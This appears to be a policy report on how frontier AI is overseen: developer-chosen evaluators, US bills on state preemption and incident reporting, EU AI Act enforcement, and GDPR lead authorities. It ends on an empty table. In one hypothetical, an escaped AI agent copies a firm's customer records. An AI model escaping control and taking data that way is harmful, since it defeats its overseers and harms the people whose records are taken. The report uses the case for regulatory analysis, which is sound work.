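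These terms were still better than those METR had accepted earlier in the year. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR (2026) said that OpenAI had not used its review to change any conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Whether a state office could test a model or rely on someone else's tests

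No state office has an equivalent route to an unreleased model. CSIS found that New York's bill originally required outside evaluations, and that a similar requirement was added to California's in July 2025 and later removed. The final versions of both only require developers to disclose whether they used any such evaluations. The Illinois audit gives a private auditor access to documents, which is different from testing a model. An attorney general could ask for a model as evidence in a lawsuit, but only after suspecting a violation, and a court might take months to set the terms of access.

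A state could test released models through the public interface, as any customer can. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Such testing would be a cheap way for a state to build some skill, but the state would learn little about how companies use models internally, which is where the 2026 incidents happened.

Relying on another body's tests is more realistic. The EEOC does this with state agencies' findings, but gives them weight only after its staff have had the chance to read the file. A state AI office would want to know at least which version of the model the evaluator tested, for how long, with which safeguards, and what the developer redacted. Without these details, it could easily misread a result. For example, CAISI might find that a model can write dangerous code when its safeguards are off. The state could not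 conclude from this that the released product would write such code for an ordinary user.

CAISI's results would be the hardest to use, because some are classified and NIST's announcement contains no promise to share any with states. METR's public reports are more accessible, and METR says what is missing from them. New York could ask developers to attach any outside evaluation to their regular risk summaries, possibly through its rulemaking power. If a company objected to providing the full text, the office could ask the evaluator to confirm privately whether the redacted evidence would change the conclusion. Most confidentiality agreements would require the developer's consent for this, so the state should ask for it before a dispute arises.

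### Choosing the easiest evaluator

Developers that choose their own evaluators have an incentive to pick an undemanding one. For example, one evaluator might insist on testing a model without safeguards and publish within two weeks, while another tests the public version and lets the company edit its report. If customers and officials treat both as "independent evaluation", the developer has reason to choose the second, which is easier and less risky. The first evaluator may then soften its terms to keep its access.

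Money could add to this pressure. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free use of their models, and it depends on them for future access. Anthropic is working with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it may find it harder than a nonprofit to publish a damaging report about a major AI developer.

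The evidence from 2026 for a race to the bottom is mixed. Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators led Altman to promise the same, and OpenAI then chose assessors with good reputations. Developers evidently want some credibility from these arrangements, and a report from an obviously compliant evaluator provides little. But OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised, and no contract or law required it to keep to the original terms. UK AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom, because Anthropic may have been responding to the US government rather than looking for an easier test.

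Evaluators could protect themselves by agreeing on a few minimum terms, especially the right to state publicly what access they had, what the developer redacted and whether it refused anything important. METR and Apollo have already negotiated versions of this. CAISI and UK AISI could also tell each other whenever a developer refuses one of them a request it has granted the other. This would work only if the White House allowed it, and it wouldn't help if a developer refused both. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access by law.

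## Bills in Congress that would keep or remove state AI oversight

During 2026, members of Congress proposed giving the Commerce Department legal powers over frontier developers that no federal evaluator had. The early drafts would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. By December, all three main bills would have left stronger state laws in place, but Congress had not passed any of the bills.

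The proposals draw on three designs, and a single bill can combine them. Under *replacement*, federal law displaces state law, and a developer answers only to a federal body. Under a *minimum standard*, often called a floor, federal rules apply to every developer, and states can demand more. Under *state enforcement*, state attorneys general can sue companies that break the federal standard.

### The December 2025 executive order

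President Trump acted against state AI laws before Congress did. His December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the department identified. It also asked for a proposed federal statute that would override conflicting state laws, except on matters such as child safety.

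A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law was invalid. Its arguments against a duty to report incidents look fairly weak. No binding federal rule on AI incidents exists for the state laws to conflict with. The task force could argue that the state laws burden interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules, which mostly affected farmers in other states. An act of Congress would be a much more serious threat to the state laws.

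### From a three-year bar to a federal minimum

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first major draft in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people used the models. Trahan's office wrote in a document that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, but the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

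The draft would have carried much of the content of the state laws into federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that it closely tracked them on safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The main change was who would run the system. LawAI, a legal research institute, explained that the draft would have moved the federal testing centre, then called CAISI, out of NIST and put it in charge of transparency rules and private auditors. State attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcement.

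Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. They had narrowed its preemption of state law after seven weeks of comments, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge went from opposing the draft to endorsing the bill, according to Capitol Releases. The bill would bar state requirements on developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting.

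For the three frontier laws, however, the July version was harsher than the June one in one way: its ban on state enforcement had no end date. The bill barred states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" in these areas, so California might have argued that its existing duties were not new. That argument would probably have failed, because the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named all three state laws as targets.

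In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. One option was to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

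Two days after Stan's article, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to set a strong federal floor and let states add to it. House proposals soon took that approach. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards.

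Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act again in November, this time keeping stronger state standards. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills: the revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

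| Proposal (2026) | Who receives reports | Who investigates | Who orders corrections | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | CAISI | CAISI and private auditors | Mainly courts | Barred for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | A Commerce under secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary in an emergency; otherwise courts | Barred with no end date |
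| Senate draft, September | Not public | Still under negotiation | Federal government could block releases | Overridden |
| SAFE AI, revised FRONTIER and MONITOR | Probably the new Commerce regulator | Evaluators under rules set by that regulator | Federal government could block dangerous models | Stronger laws stay |

The word "stronger" may cause trouble. Losing California's 15-day deadline would do little harm, because a 72-hour deadline is stricter. But a developer could argue that a duty to send a separate copy to a state office differs from the federal duty without being stronger. A federal floor should therefore expressly let states collect their own reports.

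### How states would enforce the July bill

The July FRONTIER Act would replace state AI rules with federal ones that states could help enforce. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Before suing, they would normally have to notify the US Attorney General, who could join the case.

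The federal government could also take over a case. If the US Attorney General sued first, no state could sue the same company over the same violations while that case continued. If a state had sued first, its case would pause once the Attorney General sued, and could resume only if a court dismissed the federal claims without a binding decision on the merits. This would spare a company from defending two identical lawsuits, but a slow or half-hearted federal case could keep a state out of court for years.

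The bill let the public send confidential reports to the under secretary but, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, omitted the June draft's whistleblower protections. An engineer could therefore lose her job for reporting an incident through the federal channel. California's protections would probably have survived, because the bar covered reports by developers and not the treatment of their employees, but engineers in many other states would have had less protection.

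The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would also have made its emergency procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This could have prevented two departments from giving a developer conflicting orders. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes another July proposal that would have let Homeland Security order emergency action. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order by citing the FRONTIER Act.

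### The San Francisco break-in under each design

Suppose the invented San Francisco break-in, in which an escaped agent copied a New York firm's customer records, happened after the July bill took full effect. The developer has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so the bill required it to have a licensed private verifier.

The July bill would probably have required a report where the state laws do not, because it covered any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even without injury. It did not define the phrase, so a company that shut the agent down within an hour might have claimed it never lost control.

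The developer would have to report to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the incident had occurred. California's Attorney General would also get the report if he had opted in. The under secretary would have to review the report and could order an extra assessment by the verifier, which could see the company's records and systems and talk to its staff. If the verifier decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The developer would then have seven days to describe its fixes, and the verifier would have seven more to judge them. Commerce would have both documents within four weeks of the verifier's decision.

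But the bill did not clearly require the developer to carry out the fixes, although the under secretary's rules could have done so. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the model only for an imminent risk of catastrophe, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. One theft of customer records would rarely meet that test. Like the state laws, the bill included no general duty to keep the agent's logs.

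Under pure replacement, Commerce would get the same report but the states would not. California could still investigate under general laws on fraud or computer crime, if those laws survived, but its officials might first hear of the break-in from the New York firm or the press.

Under a minimum standard, the offices in California and New York would stay open alongside the federal one. Their current definitions would probably exclude the break-in, so the state offices would be a backup only for more harmful incidents. To receive a report of the break-in, each state would have to adopt a definition as broad as the federal one.

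### If the federal office fails

The July bill gave its new under secretary many duties but few resources. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and higher pay for technical experts, while the July bill contained neither. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) put CAISI's existing appropriation at $15 million, somewhat above ABC News's figure. The July bill let the under secretary charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, whereas the fees in New York and Illinois cover the whole programme.

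An understaffed office could have kept large parts of the bill from taking effect. The duty to hire a verifier would have begun a year after the under secretary licensed the first one, so it would not have begun without a licence. State attorneys general could opt in under federal regulations, but the bill did not require the under secretary to write those regulations. Without them, the states might have had to wait indefinitely for both the reports and the right to sue.

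State reporting could also have stopped as much as six months before federal reporting began, because the bill gave the under secretary 180 days to open a channel for incident reports but did not delay its bar on state duties. During that time, a developer's only clear federal duty would have been to warn law enforcement when an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Design | Who could investigate if the federal office had no staff | Who could investigate if the federal law failed in court |
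|---|---|---|
| Replacement | State prosecutors, under general laws | The same, unless the bar on state laws also fell |
| State enforcement | State attorneys general, if reports still reached them | The same as under replacement |
| Minimum standard | State offices, for incidents their own laws cover | State offices, for incidents their own laws cover |

*Congress moves at tech pace* calls displacing named state laws "a bold bet" when the federal version might not survive court review. In the worst case, a court would strike down the federal reporting duty but leave the bar on state duties in force. Congress could prevent this by keeping state duties in force until the federal office is ready and reviving them if that office closes. The June draft's three-year limit was a cruder form of this protection. Even then, states would need time to rebuild offices they had closed, as California did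 when it took back workplace safety oversight.

### The case for one federal rule

In a 2025 draft federal statute, the policy writer Dean Ball argued for uniform federal rules because a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce, "fragments safety practices" and hurts start-ups and open-source developers most. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026) also presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork. The point about safety practices is the strongest, because duplicate reports distract the people handling an incident. The point about start-ups is weaker for these laws, since few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model.

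National security is probably a better reason for federal leadership. Federal staff can read classified test results and compare an incident with intelligence about foreign hackers. Experts in testing frontier models are scarce, so one well-funded federal team would probably do better work than several state teams competing for the same people. But Congress would have to fund that team, which the July bill did not do.

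### The case for keeping state offices

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) likewise objected to leaving oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. States have indeed acted faster than Congress. Three had enacted frontier laws by July 2026, while Congress had still not passed one in December.

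States may also be quicker to revise their laws as models change. The July bill let the under secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. A state free to set its own threshold could respond in its next legislative session.

Local accountability matters most when federal officials don't want to act. Voters in California, New York and Illinois elect their attorneys general, who don't answer to the president and can take up a case that federal officials would prefer to drop. But an ambitious attorney general might bring a weak case for publicity. Giving federal officials the right to join such cases would help with this problem without shutting the state out.

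Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports state oversight of AI, has also proposed a framework with narrow, conditional preemption. The government would test models itself until a private testing market develops, and would keep the power to step in afterwards.

A federal minimum could provide most of the benefit of uniformity without closing any state office. If Congress set a 72-hour reporting rule with a broad definition, California and New York could approve it under their existing deferral clauses, and one report could satisfy all three governments. Illinois could join if the federal law also required suitable audits. Congress would only have to also require the federal office to send each state a copy of the report the same day.

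## The EU AI Office and national market surveillance authorities

The bills before Congress in late 2026 would create a federal regulator and leave the states some powers. The European Union already divides AI oversight between two levels of government. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems in the EU's own institutions.

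The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems that model developers build themselves, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, until December 2027 at the earliest. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models since August 2026, but many countries were late in appointing the authorities that are supposed to enforce the other rules.

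### Article 75 after the 2026 amendments

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Article 75 covers AI systems built on those models. The original 2024 wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" a system if the same provider had developed both it and its model. That wording did not settle whether national authorities could also act.

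The European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems, including when one company in a corporate group trains the model and another sells the product. A second category covers systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so ChatGPT probably falls under the AI Office on both grounds.

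National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when the same company made both the system and its underlying model. These include products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also supervise systems provided by police forces, border authorities and banks. Most of these fields already have specialist supervisors.

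Under the Act, a *deployer* is a business or public body that uses an AI system. Deployers remain under national supervision unless they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. If a hotel chain screens job applicants with a model developer's own hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the hotel chain.

The amendments also set out how the two levels must work together:

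- **Incident reports.** Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's control report serious incidents to the AI Office. It must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.
- **Assistance.** National authorities must help the AI Office, including with inspections. They can investigate on its behalf in their own territory, and must assist when it needs access to a public authority's data or AI system.
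- **Requests.** A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't.
- **Warnings.** The AI Office must notify the national authority before it restricts a system in that country or removes it from the market.

A provision that the amendments left unchanged helps national authorities that need information about a model. It matters most when the model and the product come from different companies.

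### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Article 73 sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days for the companies that sign it.

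| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement across several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
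| Follow-up | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

These deadlines are maximums, and under both sets of rules urgent cases should be reported sooner. Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If an employer notices a problem on Monday and tells the tool's provider on Thursday, a two-day deadline may already have passed.

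The Code's follow-up reports are a clear improvement on the American state laws, which leave updates to the developer. But the Code is voluntary. A developer that has not signed it must still report, but not within a fixed number of days.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It announced a draft and a reporting template that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The draft (European Commission, 2025) does not cover incidents involving models with systemic risk, so a company that makes both models and products has to consult two sets of instructions.

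### A hiring tool that causes harm in two countries

Suppose that in January 2028 a Dublin company launches a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool runs on a general-purpose model from an unrelated American developer. A supermarket chain in Italy and a hotel group in Lithuania buy it. On Monday 6 March the Dublin company learns that the tool has been marking down women who took time off to raise children.

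Hiring tools count as high-risk only from 2 December 2027. A tool already on the market by then is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly.

Nobody has been physically hurt, but a serious incident includes a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. Sex discrimination in hiring would probably qualify. The ordinary deadline would then be 21 March. However, under the Act, an infringement is widespread if it harms people's collective interests in at least two countries other than the provider's own. Italy and Lithuania meet that test, so the Dublin company should report by Wednesday 8 March. If the harm had occurred in Italy and Ireland, the company would probably have had the full 15 days.

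A company reports harm to the authorities in the countries where it occurred. If it occurred in Italy and Lithuania, those are Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency and Lithuania's Communications Regulatory Authority. Each can open its own case, and neither leads. They have seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission and their national bodies for fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, contrasts this system with data protection law, which requires authorities to cooperate through a "one-stop shop" in cross-border cases.

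The Dublin company must also investigate the incident without delay. It must tell the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The reporting sections of the American state laws have no such rule. The European rule only requires a warning, though, and doesn't bind the American developer. If that developer updated its model in the same week, the tool might start ranking applicants differently before anyone had tested it.

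#### Getting information about the tool and the model

Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the two authorities are entitled to full access to the tool's documentation and to the data the Dublin company used to train and test it. They can see its source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed or been insufficient. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, considers even this power excessive in most cases, partly because many authorities could not interpret the code. A small product inspectorate may lack that expertise, but an authority could hire experts, and the conditions already make source code a last resort.

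The cause may lie in the model, which the Dublin company knows little about. The Italian authority should first ask for the information it needs. If it still cannot finish its investigation, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office can compel the model's developer to provide the information, and within 30 days must give the authority whatever the Office considers relevant. The AI Office therefore controls what the Italian investigators see, and an official there might leave out a test result whose importance only the investigators would recognise.

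The Dublin company can also complain to the AI Office. Since August 2026, companies that build on a model have been able to file complaints about its developer, including over missing technical documentation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

#### Starting a joint investigation

Either authority or the Commission can propose a joint investigation under Article 74. Italy might propose that it examine the ranking results while Lithuania interviews the employers. Inviting Ireland would also make sense, because the company's engineers and records are there. Joint investigations are for categories of high-risk system that present a serious risk in two or more countries, so the authorities would first need evidence of such a risk. The AI Office helps coordinate the investigation.

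Article 74 lets authorities propose a joint investigation, but it does not oblige anyone to accept, set a deadline for an answer, or specify who drafts the findings. Lithuania could decline and run a separate case, and the Dublin company might then have to answer the same questions twice. A worksharing agreement like the EEOC's could settle these points in advance.

The authorities could also reach different conclusions. If Italy banned the tool, Lithuania could object, and the Commission would consult Italy and the company before deciding whether the ban was justified. CMS expects this procedure to resolve most differences of interpretation. But it begins only after one country has acted, so it cannot prevent duplicate investigations.

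### The same tool from the model's own developer

If the Dublin company had trained the model itself, the AI Office would take over most of the case, even though the harm and the employers would be the same.

| Step | Model from another company | Model and tool from the same company |
|---|---|---|
| First report goes to | Italian and Lithuanian authorities | AI Office, which informs the Irish authority |
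| Who investigates the tool's maker | Italian and Lithuanian authorities | AI Office |
| Who investigates the employers | Italian and Lithuanian authorities | Italian and Lithuanian authorities |
| Who can demand model information | AI Office, for the national authorities | AI Office, for its own case |
| Who can fine the tool's maker | Italian and Lithuanian authorities | AI Office |

The rule for forwarding reports works poorly in this example. The AI Office must inform the authority in the provider's country, Ireland, where nobody was harmed. Article 75 does not expressly require it to send the report to Italy or Lithuania, whose authorities still supervise the employers. The Office could do so voluntarily, and it would probably have to inform the two countries' equality bodies, because the part of Article 73 that requires this still applies. It would be better if the Office routinely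 sent a copy to every country where the harm occurred.

The Italian authority could ask the supermarket chain how it used the rankings and whether a person had checked them. If the answers suggested a fault in the tool, the authority would have to send a request to the AI Office through Italy's *single point of contact*, the authority that represents a country with several market surveillance authorities. After four months it might learn only that the AI Office intended to open a case, and by then applicants rejected in March would have found other jobs or given up.

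But the AI Office has strong powers once it acts. CMS examined the Act in 2024 and found that the Office lacked specific investigative powers. The 2026 amendments add them for these systems. AI Office staff can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question employees, and order the company to keep data and explain how its system works. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation risks penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

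The order to keep data would fill the gap that the American state laws leave for logs and old versions of models. But inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, so if the engineers and servers were in San Francisco, the AI Office would have to rely on written demands and the threat of fines.

### Testing a model under Article 92

The AI Office can also evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92. It may do so to judge compliance when the documents it has demanded are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the European AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the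 developer about internal tests and safeguards.

In the hiring example, AI Office staff could submit thousands of invented CVs that differed only in whether the applicant had taken parental leave. This would help show whether the bias came from the model or from something the Dublin company had added. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over models when they need that help.

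The AI Office has a legal right to access, which is a major advantage over the American and British government evaluators, who depend on developers' consent. It is less clear how far that right extends before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the power as covering unreleased models. Yet the *New York Times*, as Uuk summarises it, found it unclear how the Act applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. A developer could use the same argument to resist a demand for access to an unreleased model.

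The AI Office also has few people to do the testing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in late July, and the *Times* reported about 40 people in the AI safety unit two months later. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU budget. The Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and each such inquiry takes specialists away from other work.

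### What the authorities may pass on

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, as well as inspections, court proceedings and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it for the purpose for which they requested it.

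Within the EU, these rules still allow authorities to exchange information and warn one another. Italy could send Lithuania the Dublin company's test results, and Lithuania would then have to protect them. For certain sensitive police, border and asylum systems, if disclosure would endanger security, an authority must first consult the authority that supplied the information and the body using the system.

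Sharing information outside the EU is harder. The Commission and member states may give confidential information to a foreign regulator only where necessary and under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. California's emergency office or UK AISI would first need such an arrangement, and UK AISI might not qualify because it has no regulatory powers. California's law does not list foreign bodies among those that may receive its reports. If an agent caused harm in both San Francisco and Berlin, the quickest lawful way to inform authorities in both places might be for the developer to send them the same report.

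The amendments also let the AI Office use what it collects under its new investigative powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. For services also subject to the EU's law on online platforms, such as ChatGPT, the amending law's introduction says that officials may reuse information from one regime in the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from open-ended searches, but it could force two teams within the Commission to request the same document separately.

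### Countries without an authority

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and most missed the deadline. In the latest full count, on 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that 9 of the 27 had designated both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that approves testing bodies. Another 12 had proposed or partly completed their arrangements, and 6 had appointed none. The total has probably risen since, because several laws were close to adoption, including a Polish bill that the lower house had passed on 11 June.

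Even that count may overstate some countries' progress. The institute lists Denmark as complete because of a law in force since August 2025. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to file complaints. The 2025 law may not cover the rules that took effect in August 2026, which would explain the difference.

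*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study based on information gathered up to July 2025, attributed the delays to disputes over which national body should get the work, slow legislatures, and political events such as Germany's early election.

CMS counted about 2,000 market surveillance authorities and 208 fundamental rights bodies, and wrote that the member states had complied with their duty to notify them. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's table. The larger figure apparently covers existing regulators for every kind of product that might contain AI, including the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. It is a better estimate of how many bodies could eventually apply the Act than of how many were ready.

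If the hiring tool had caused harm in Belgium instead of Lithuania, and Belgium still had no market surveillance authority, the Dublin company would have had nowhere in Belgium to send its report. Nobody there could have requested information about the model. Belgium's equality body would also have lost a source of evidence, because under the amended Act such bodies must get documents through the market surveillance authority. It could still have used its own powers under discrimination law.

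The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that the Commission can open an infringement procedure against a country that has not appointed an authority. This can take years, and the AI Office cannot do the missing authority's work in the meantime. Federal OSHA could send its own inspectors when California stopped inspecting private workplaces, but the AI Office has exclusive competence only over the systems listed in Article 75. Postponing the high-risk rules limits the damage for now. But the Act's bans and its duty to label AI-generated content already apply, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that national authorities share responsibility for enforcement.

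### The cases that national authorities lose

Exclusive competence takes some of the most important cases away from national authorities. An Italian regulator may speak the rejected applicants' language and know Italian employment practice, yet it can't investigate the company that made the tool. National authorities will lose more cases if model developers sell more finished products. CMS expects difficult questions about agents in particular, since an agent from a model's own developer would in principle come under the AI Office even when a local business uses it for a local task.

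The introduction to the amending law, which the Commission first proposed in November 2025, gives the reasons for the change. The Commission already had sole charge of general-purpose models, so putting the AI Office in charge of the products built on them was meant to make supervision more coherent and effective, especially given the reach of those products. The Commission also enforces the EU's platform law on large platforms, and can consider both sets of rules together. It had separately cited delays in designating national authorities as a threat to the Act's application. National governments accepted the centralised model, and MLex's *EU countries refine centralized governance in AI Act changes* reported that their redraft consolidated the AI Office's powers while adding procedural protections for companies.

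These are good reasons for the AI Office to lead, since few national authorities could test a frontier model and 27 investigations of one chatbot would waste time. They are weaker reasons for excluding every other authority, because a single supervisor can be slow, short of staff or under political pressure. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the Hugging Face break-in that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The *Times* reported that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate more strongly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

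If the AI Office declines a national authority's request, it must give reasons, but the authority cannot open its own case against the provider under the Act. EU lawmakers could let the authority proceed when the AI Office refuses or misses the four-month deadline, and still keep most of the benefits of central supervision.

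## Data protection and the choice of lead authority in Europe

EU data protection law gives national authorities more ways to challenge the authority in charge than the AI Act does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives each company that handles personal data across borders a single lead authority, determined by where the company has its main European office. A company could therefore, in principle, choose its regulator through where it locates that office.

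Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok answer mainly to Ireland's data protection authority. OpenAI came under the same authority in February 2024, while Italy was investigating ChatGPT. Two years later, a court in Rome held that Italy had lost the right to fine OpenAI because of this change.

### How the rule works

A company's *main establishment* is normally its central office in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and can have those decisions carried out, that office counts instead. If a company has only one EU office, it answers to the authority of that country. If it has no EU office, it has no lead authority, and each national authority can act against it within its own country.

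Suppose a woman in Berlin wants to complain about a chatbot company based in Dublin. She can file with Berlin's data protection authority, which sends the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and remains her point of contact. The DPC investigates and writes a draft decision. Under Article 60 of the GDPR, it must send the draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If none objects, the draft binds the DPC and those authorities.

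If the DPC rejects an objection, Article 65 requires it to refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The board has up to two months to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it can't, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The DPC then has a month to issue a final decision that follows the board's. A dispute over a draft should end about four and a half months after the draft is issued. The GDPR sets no comparable limit on the investigation before the draft.

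Under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can impose measures in its own country for up to three months and ask the board for a quick binding decision. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, did both in 2023. It banned Meta from targeting advertisements at Norwegians based on their online behaviour. That October, the board told Ireland to extend the ban to all countries that apply the GDPR.

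### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI before the company had a lead authority in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from handling Italians' data. It did not need the urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR, because OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU.

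The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April in return for a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante's intervention did not involve a fine, and it was probably the most effective response to ChatGPT's launch by any European data protection authority.

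Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened their own inquiries that year. The board set up a task force in April 2023 to coordinate them, but it had no lead investigator, and its May 2024 report gave only preliminary views. By March 2026, only Italy's authority had published a final decision on the launch.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
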